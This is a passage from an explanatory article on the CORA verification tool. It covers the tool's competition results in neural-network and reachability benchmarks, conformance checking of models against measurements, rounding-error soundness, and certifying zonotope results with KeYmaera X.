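| malbeware | Malware detection | 150 | 88 | 9 | 64.7 |
| soundnessbench | Test for false proofs | 50 | 18 | 0 | 36.0 |
| cifar100 | Image classification | 200 | 0 | 10 | 5.3 |
| tinyimagenet | Image classification | 200 | 0 | 5 | 2.9 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

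CORA proved nothing on cifar100 and tinyimagenet, whose networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The designers made these benchmarks harder by removing the images that a simpler method could verify. Still, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of the 200 problems in cifar100 and 175 of the 200 in tinyimagenet. Size alone doesn't explain CORA's failures, since it received full marks on tllverifybench, which includes much larger networks. But the tllverifybench networks have only two inputs, while the cifar100 networks have 3,072, and splitting the input set is much less effective with so many inputs.

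On the cersyve benchmark, CORA answered 11 of 12 problems correctly but scored zero because of one wrong answer. Its only other wrong answer under the main scoring was on a sentence classification benchmark. Missing counterexamples also count as wrong answers, so neither case is necessarily a false proof.

The 18 proofs on SoundnessBench are more worrying. The α,β-CROWN team designed all 50 problems in this benchmark to have counterexamples, yet CORA reported 18 of them as safe and received points for them under the main scoring. When Kaulen and colleagues also calculated the results with a tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples, all 18 counted as wrong. This brought CORA's total number of wrong results to 20, though it still came fourth. NeuralSAT had 12 such wrong results on the same benchmark.

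The benchmark's designers write that a claimed proof here probably indicates a bug. But a tolerance of one millionth changed the verdict on all 18, which suggests that the counterexamples lie very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Rounding errors can change the verdict in such cases, and the organisers had seen counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another. Either explanation gives users who need a proof reason to be careful with results that hold only by a tiny margin.

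The organisers changed the rules for 2026 so that a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it violates the specification without any tolerance. A counterexample that falls short of violating it by at most 0.0001 in the output still earns full points.

CORA came seventh of eight tools in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Between 2024 and 2025, the team switched from mainly polynomial zonotopes to ordinary zonotopes with specification-based refinement, and CORA overtook nnenum and NNV. The new method may have caused this, but the benchmarks also changed, and two of the tools that had beaten CORA in 2024 did not return. In 2026, CORA came sixth of 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). NNV finished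 one place ahead of it, and Vibecheck, which had not competed in 2025, came second.

CORA's developers also help run VNN-COMP. Ladner co-wrote its last two reports, and its website lists him and Koller among the evaluation chairs for 2026. The organisers publish the result files, so outsiders can check the scores.

### Checking a model against measurements

A CORA proof holds only for the model it analyzes, whether or not that model includes a neural network. For example, a proof about a robot arm doesn't apply if the real arm's joints have more friction than the model allows for.

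The model has to cover everything the real system does. Althoff and colleagues define this property, reachset conformance, as

$$\forall t,\ \forall u(\cdot)\in\mathcal{U}:\quad \mathrm{Reach}_t(S_I,u(\cdot))\subseteq\mathrm{Reach}_t(S_A,u(\cdot)).$$

Here S_I is the real system and S_A the model. At every time and for every input signal, the model's reachable outputs must contain every output the real system can produce. If the model then never reaches an unsafe output, neither does the real system. Hendrik Roehm, Astrid Rausch and Althoff showed in 2022 that this condition is sufficient and necessary for safety properties to transfer from the model to the real system.

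CORA's `isconform` operator checks whether recorded measurements from a real machine lie inside the model's reachable outputs, because nobody can compute the machine's own reachable set. The recordings can also come from a more detailed model, to test the simpler model against it.

For example, take a model with one state and an unknown disturbance w:

$$x_{k+1}=0.5\,x_k+w_k,\qquad |w_k|\le c.$$

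The system starts at 1, and a sensor then measures 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15. Each measurement sets a minimum for c:

| Step | Reachable set | Measurement | Smallest c that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ± c | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 ± 1.5c | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.125 ± 1.75c | 0.15 | 0.014 |

With c = 0.05, the check fails at the first step. The smallest value that covers all three measurements is 0.1. A larger value would also cover them, but it would enlarge every reachable set and make safety proofs harder.

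Suppose an engineer uses c = 0.1 to prove that the state never exceeds 0.65 at step 1. The proof succeeds because the model can reach at most 0.6. In a later run, the sensor measures 0.7. The proof is still correct for the model, but the real system has exceeded the limit. Raising c to 0.2 makes the model cover all the measurements again, and the proof now correctly fails because the model can exceed 0.65.

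A single measurement can thus refute conformance, but however many measurements a model conforms to, a larger disturbance could still break conformance in a future run. Engineers can reduce this risk, though not eliminate it, by testing under varied conditions, adding a margin to c, and checking the finished model against recordings they set aside.

### Building a model that covers the data

CORA's `conform` operator automates the hand calculation in the example. In its basic form, it takes the equations and the shape of the uncertainty sets from the user, then scales these sets to make the reachable outputs as small as possible while still covering every measurement. The widths in the table grow in proportion to c, and the same holds for linear systems with many uncertainties, so the task is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently even when it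 is large.

For linear systems, CORA can also move the centres of the uncertainty sets. In the example, letting w range from −0.033 to 0.1 is enough to cover all three measurements, so the width of the range falls from 0.2 to 0.133. But this model cannot reproduce the measured run, because its next state after 0.6 is at least 0.267 and the sensor measured 0.2. The reachable set contains 0.2 only because other trajectories reach it.

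Reachset conformance allows this because it compares sets at each time and doesn't require the model to reproduce whole trajectories. That is enough for a safety proof that starts from 1. An engineer who wants to restart the computation from each new measurement would have to add the step from 0.6 to 0.2 as a separate test case and widen the range of w again.

If the user doesn't know some of the numbers in the equations, such as the 0.5 in the example, `conform` can estimate them before or together with the uncertainty sets. This requires nonlinear optimisation, which is harder. If the equations themselves are unknown, CORA can search for them by genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones. CORA can also process recordings in batches and give older ones less weight. The model can then adapt to a machine's wear, but may no longer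 cover the oldest data.

The `identify` operator, new in v2026, finds a model that fits recorded trajectories as closely as possible. It can produce linear, nonlinear and hybrid models. For nonlinear ones, the user can choose the building blocks of the equations, such as quadratic or trigonometric terms. In one example from the manual, CORA simulates a system with the matrix on the left and recovers the one on the right from the trajectory:

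$$\begin{bmatrix}-0.7&-2\\2&-0.7\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}-0.7034&-1.9941\\1.9745&-0.6953\end{bmatrix}$$

The fit is close but not exact, even with simulated data, so it provides no guarantee. The user can pass an identified model to `conform`, which adds enough uncertainty to cover the measurements. In v2026, `conform` accepts only discrete-time models. These describe the system only at the sampling times, so a proof based on one doesn't cover what the system does between measurements.

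## How does CORA compare with other reachability tools?

Developers of reachability tools mostly compare them in ARCH-COMP, a competition at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. CORA has taken part since the first edition in 2017. Three 2026 reports cover CORA, all titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) deal with linear systems; Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) with nonlinear ones; and Sasaki and colleagues with systems controlled by neural networks.

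### How the competition works

The developers agree on the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join. Each team chooses its tool's settings and submits the tool as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers publish the code and the computing times but do not rank the tools, because any choice of benchmarks suits some tools better than others. In the linear and neural-network categories, all tools run on the same machine.

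Althoff has a stake in the results. He edits the proceedings with Goran Frehse and Luca Geretti, a developer of the rival tool Ariadne, and co-wrote all three reports. The linear and nonlinear results went through what the organisers call an independent repeatability evaluation. But Tobias Ladner, a CORA developer, built the submission server for the neural-network category and co-wrote the competition's 2026 repeatability report.

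Other safeguards require less trust in the CORA team. Developers of competing tools set up their own entries and sign the same reports, and anyone can download the Docker images and rerun them. The linear category also includes problems that no developer sees in advance. These safeguards do more to prevent errors in the numbers than in the text, and some passages in the reports contradict the tables next to them.

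### Linear systems

Only CORA and JuliaReach, an open-source suite written in the Julia language, entered the linear category in 2026. Older tools such as SpaceEx stayed away. The eight benchmarks come in 44 versions. CORA has a computing time for 43 of them, and JuliaReach for 33 when it analyses the systems in continuous time, as CORA does. This selection gives the times in seconds:

| Benchmark | Version | CORA | JuliaReach |
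|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1,000 variables | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Heat | 125,000 variables | 1,193 | – |
| Beam | 2,000 variables, constant load | 37 | 3.7 |
| Beam | 2,000 variables, varying load | 68 | 869 |
| Random | 50 variables | 0.4 | 14.7 |
| Random | 5,000 variables | 27 | – |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | abort at any time | 239 | – |
| Gearbox | first of two initial sets | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Brake | 1,001 jumps at fixed times | 23 | 0.1 |
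| Powertrain | 51 variables, full initial set | 227 | 0.009 |

The organisers think the random benchmarks best reflect how a tool performs in practice. On the other problems, experts can tune their tool for each task, but most users lack the time or knowledge to do this. A program therefore generates the random problems on the evaluation server, and the tools have to solve them without expert tuning. To make a problem hard, the program computes a reachable set with a chosen amount of over-approximation and places the unsafe sets at its border. A tool cannot prove safety if its set extends past this border into an unsafe set.

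CORA solved all six random problems, which have 10 to 5,000 state variables, in at most 46 seconds each. JuliaReach has listed times for only the three smallest. The third of these times is doubtful, because Althoff, Carraro and colleagues list it as 779 seconds but also write that JuliaReach crashed on that problem.

The two teams had not prepared equally for this test. CORA used algorithms designed to choose their own settings, while JuliaReach ran a simple loop that halved the time step until the proof succeeded or the step became too small. The test also had only six problems, all strongly damped systems that hardly oscillate. Earlier errors tend to shrink over time in such systems, which makes it easier to keep the sets tight. Still, CORA solved every version of the beam benchmark, which has very little damping.

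The heat benchmark tests how well the tools handle large systems. It models the temperature in a block of material at a grid of points, with one state variable per point. CORA solved the version with 125,000 variables in 1,193 seconds, using a Krylov method, which approximates the effect of the matrix exponential on selected vectors without computing the whole matrix. JuliaReach solved this version only in discrete time, in 3,180 seconds, so its result does not cover what happens between the time steps. Neither tool solved the version with a million variables, for which the system matrix alone would take up eight terabytes if stored in full.

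JuliaReach is much faster than CORA on some hybrid systems. The powertrain benchmark models a car's drive shaft and gears, including the small gap that opens between gears when they change direction. CORA took 9.7 to 227 seconds on the benchmark's six versions, and JuliaReach took at most 0.13. Part of the difference arises because CORA divided the two-second manoeuvre into 4,000 to 20,000 time steps, while JuliaReach needed at most about 1,000. The step counts cannot explain a factor of up to 25,000, and the organisers give no reason for it. The benchmark comes from a 2012 paper by Althoff and Krogh, so a problem from CORA's developer doesn't necessarily favour CORA.

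In the spacecraft benchmark, a craft approaches a target and may have to abort. CORA was slower than JuliaReach but completed all nine versions that the organisers expect to be safe, while JuliaReach completed five. The four that JuliaReach did not complete all have an uncertain abort time, although it completed two others of that kind.

### Nonlinear systems

Six tools entered the nonlinear category. CORA, JuliaReach, Ariadne and DynIbex compute reachable sets. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, which derives safety step by step from logical rules. PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function whose values show that no trajectory can get from the initial states to the unsafe ones. The four set-based tools needed these times in seconds:

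| Benchmark | CORA | JuliaReach | DynIbex | Ariadne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic scenario | 152 | 32* | 573 | – |
| Chemical reaction, hardest version | 310 | 217 | 6,432 | 594 |
| Coupled van der Pol oscillator | 571 | 0.4 | 1,028 | – |
| Enzyme model, largest initial set | 248 | 0.9 | 1,820 | 299 |
| Predator and prey | 9.6 | 1.6 | 21 | 81 |
| Space rendezvous | 37 | 61 | 141 | – |
| Power system | 299 | – | – | – |

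The asterisk marks an easier problem. In the traffic scenario, disturbances can push the car in a different direction at every moment, but JuliaReach treats them as unknown constants.

CORA is the only one of the six tools with a result for all seven benchmarks. But it was the fastest set-based tool on only one benchmark that others also solved, the space rendezvous. JuliaReach was fast without losing accuracy. In the enzyme model, JuliaReach's final range for the variable of interest was 0.031 wide, compared with 0.060 for CORA.

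The van der Pol benchmark shows how much expert help CORA can need. It consists of two coupled oscillators with an uncertain coupling strength, which makes the system strongly nonlinear. The CORA team split the initial set into 13 parts and followed each for 1,400 time steps. They also placed two artificial guard sets across the trajectories by hand, because intersecting the reachable set with them shrinks it. Without this, the set would have grown uncontrollably. JuliaReach needed no splitting and finished in 0.4 seconds.

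Geretti and colleagues write that numerical problems kept CORA from finishing in a reasonable time and that only JuliaReach handled the benchmark properly, but they list a time of 571 seconds for CORA in their table. The table is more likely to be right, since they also print CORA's settings and a plot of its reachable set. The sentence about numerical problems may be left over from an earlier year.

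A theorem prover has a clear advantage on the chemical reaction problem, in which three substances turn into one another. The tools must show that the computed range for the total concentration is narrower than 0.00001 after 40 seconds. The three rates of change add up to zero, so the total never changes, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds. CORA had to keep the range narrow over 16,501 to 25,960 time steps, depending on the version.

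The power-system benchmark is CORA's clearest success in this category. It models a standard test network with 14 buses, the points where generators, loads and power lines connect. A fault cuts the power at one bus for 0.03 seconds, and the tools must prove that the whole reachable set later lies within the initial set again. The model combines 15 differential equations with 27 algebraic equations, which must hold at every moment. JuliaReach has no method for such systems, and Ariadne can handle only simpler forms of them. DynIbex covered only half a second of the required five. CORA covered all five in 299 seconds of computing time, using knowledge of the network to split the model into two parts when bounding the linearisation error. Althoff introduced both the benchmark and the splitting method in the same 2014 paper, which gave CORA an advantage.

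### Neural-network controllers

CORA joined this category in 2022. In 2026 it competed with JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2025, to networks that control machines. The 12 benchmarks come in 23 versions, of which CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 21, with 14 proofs and seven violations. JuliaReach settled 15. Immrax reported six results, but it assumes that the network reacts continuously, while in the benchmarks it acts at fixed intervals. Some of the times, again in seconds:

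| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | undecided |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 227* | undecided | – |
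| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided |

CORA's strongest result is on the quadrotor problem, which models a drone with twelve state variables. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 parts and took about 100 times as long as CORA. CORA did worse on the double pendulum, which both of the other tools in the table verified. On the docking problem, CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew uncontrollably.

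The asterisk marks a proof for a smaller problem. The CORA team shrank the initial set for the pole to 40% of its size in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

Some of the other proofs also cover less than the original task. In an aircraft benchmark that accounts for eight of the 23 versions, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the aircraft should stay safe whatever the choice. CORA checked only two fixed rules for choosing. For one initial climb rate, it proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot always takes the worst.

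Unlike the VNN-COMP totals, the navigation benchmark gives direct evidence on set-based training. A robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using one of two networks of the same size, only one of which had set-based training. CORA verified the set-trained network about 180 times as fast as the other, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times as fast. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network. This is a single pair of networks, but set-based training helped the other two tools as well as CORA, whose developers proposed the method.

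The organisers have run all tools on the same hardware since 2023, and they kept the same benchmarks from 2025 to 2026. CORA's results and run times barely changed between those two years. JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time for the less robust double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers in this category are still small, with at most a thousand neurons.

### Rounding errors and proofs

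CORA's algorithms guarantee an over-approximation if the computer calculates exactly, but MATLAB normally stores numbers with about 16 digits and rounds the result of each operation. To keep the guarantee, a tool must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or enlarge the set by a bound on the rounding errors.

In a report by Geretti and colleagues, the developers of Ariadne and DynIbex state that their tools account for rounding errors, and JuliaReach's developers call their nonlinear algorithm numerically sound. Althoff and Perschl make no such claim in their description of CORA.

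CORA lets users set a tolerance when they test whether one set contains another. Althoff and colleagues recommend using it to counteract floating-point errors. A higher tolerance makes CORA more likely to count points near the border as inside. This helps when rounding would wrongly make a proof fail, but it does not protect against a false proof, and can make one more likely if the containing set is the set of safe states.

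*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), which Althoff co-authored, states that current reachability tools give no end-to-end guarantee against rounding errors and that nobody has formally verified a tool based on zonotopes. It argues that verifying the code itself would take a prohibitive amount of work. The claim about rounding errors is too broad if Ariadne and DynIbex give the guarantees their developers describe, but it fits what is known about CORA.

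Rounding errors probably have a tiny effect on most CORA proofs. Rounding changes a number near 1 by about 10⁻¹⁶, so even a million such errors in the same direction would add up to only about 10⁻¹⁰, unless later steps magnify them. That is too small to matter for proofs with a comfortable safety margin, but it may matter for CORA's disputed proofs in VNN-COMP.

Even with careful rounding, a verifier can be wrong about a neural network, because the network on a real machine may add its numbers in a different order from the verifier, or with fewer digits. The order can change the result. In ordinary double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ nine times gives 10¹⁶, because the computer rounds away each 1, but adding the nine 1s together first gives 10¹⁶ + 8. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that zonotope-based verification is therefore not sound in general for deployed networks, and that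 a full guarantee would probably take too much computation.

### Checking the results with a theorem prover

Hellwig and colleagues propose leaving the fast tool unverified and checking its output with KeYmaera X. They apply this to control envelopes, which specify the control inputs a machine may use in each state. A numerical program first computes a zonotope of states and inputs. From any point in it, the machine stays within its limits until the next measurement and can then choose another permitted input. If that holds for one period, it holds for every later one, so KeYmaera X only has to confirm one period to show that the machine is always safe.

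The hardest part is to prove that one zonotope lies inside another. Suppose the inner one has centre c and generators G, and the outer one has centre b and generators H. It is enough to find a matrix Γ and a vector β with

$$H\Gamma=G,\qquad b-c=H\beta,\qquad \|(\Gamma,\beta)\|_\infty\le 1.$$

The first two conditions express the inner generators and the shift between the centres in terms of the outer generators. The third requires the absolute values in each row of Γ and β to add up to at most 1, so that every factor of the outer zonotope stays within its permitted range. In a one-dimensional example, the inner set runs from −0.4 to 0.6 and the outer set from −1 to 1. Then c = 0.1, G = 0.5, b = 0 and H = 1, which gives Γ = 0.5 and β = −0.1. Their absolute values add up to 0.6, so the outer set contains the inner set.

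An ordinary program can search for Γ and β quickly with rounded numbers, and KeYmaera X only has to check the answer. Rounding would make the equation HΓ = G inexact, so the method allows a small error in it and requires a matching margin in the third condition. In the example, the margin is 0.4.

Both published examples, a moving mass and a jet engine, have only two state variables. Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containment by eye on a plot, although their theorem would allow a formal proof. The certified model of the moving mass also appears to omit the disturbance. A disturbance of up to 0.1 can change the velocity by up to 0.1t in time t, but their error bound is only 0.000001t.

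Two members of that team, Qian and Platzer, went further in *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (2026), using KeYmaera X to certify 100 consecutive zonotopes for a linear system with five variables. They proved that the first zonotope covers the first time step and that each zonotope, moved forward by one time step, lies inside the next. The zonotopes came from JuliaReach, and Qian and Platzer enlarged them by about 0.00001 to allow for rounding.

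CORA also produces zonotopes, so the same check should work for its results on comparable systems. It would catch programming errors as well as rounding errors, because it does not use the code that computed the sets. But the example has no inputs or disturbances, and most of CORA's applications have them. Nonlinear systems are still harder to certify. In ARCH-COMP 2026, KeYmaera X needed 23 million proof steps to certify the enzyme model for 0.1 time units, while the benchmark requires 20.
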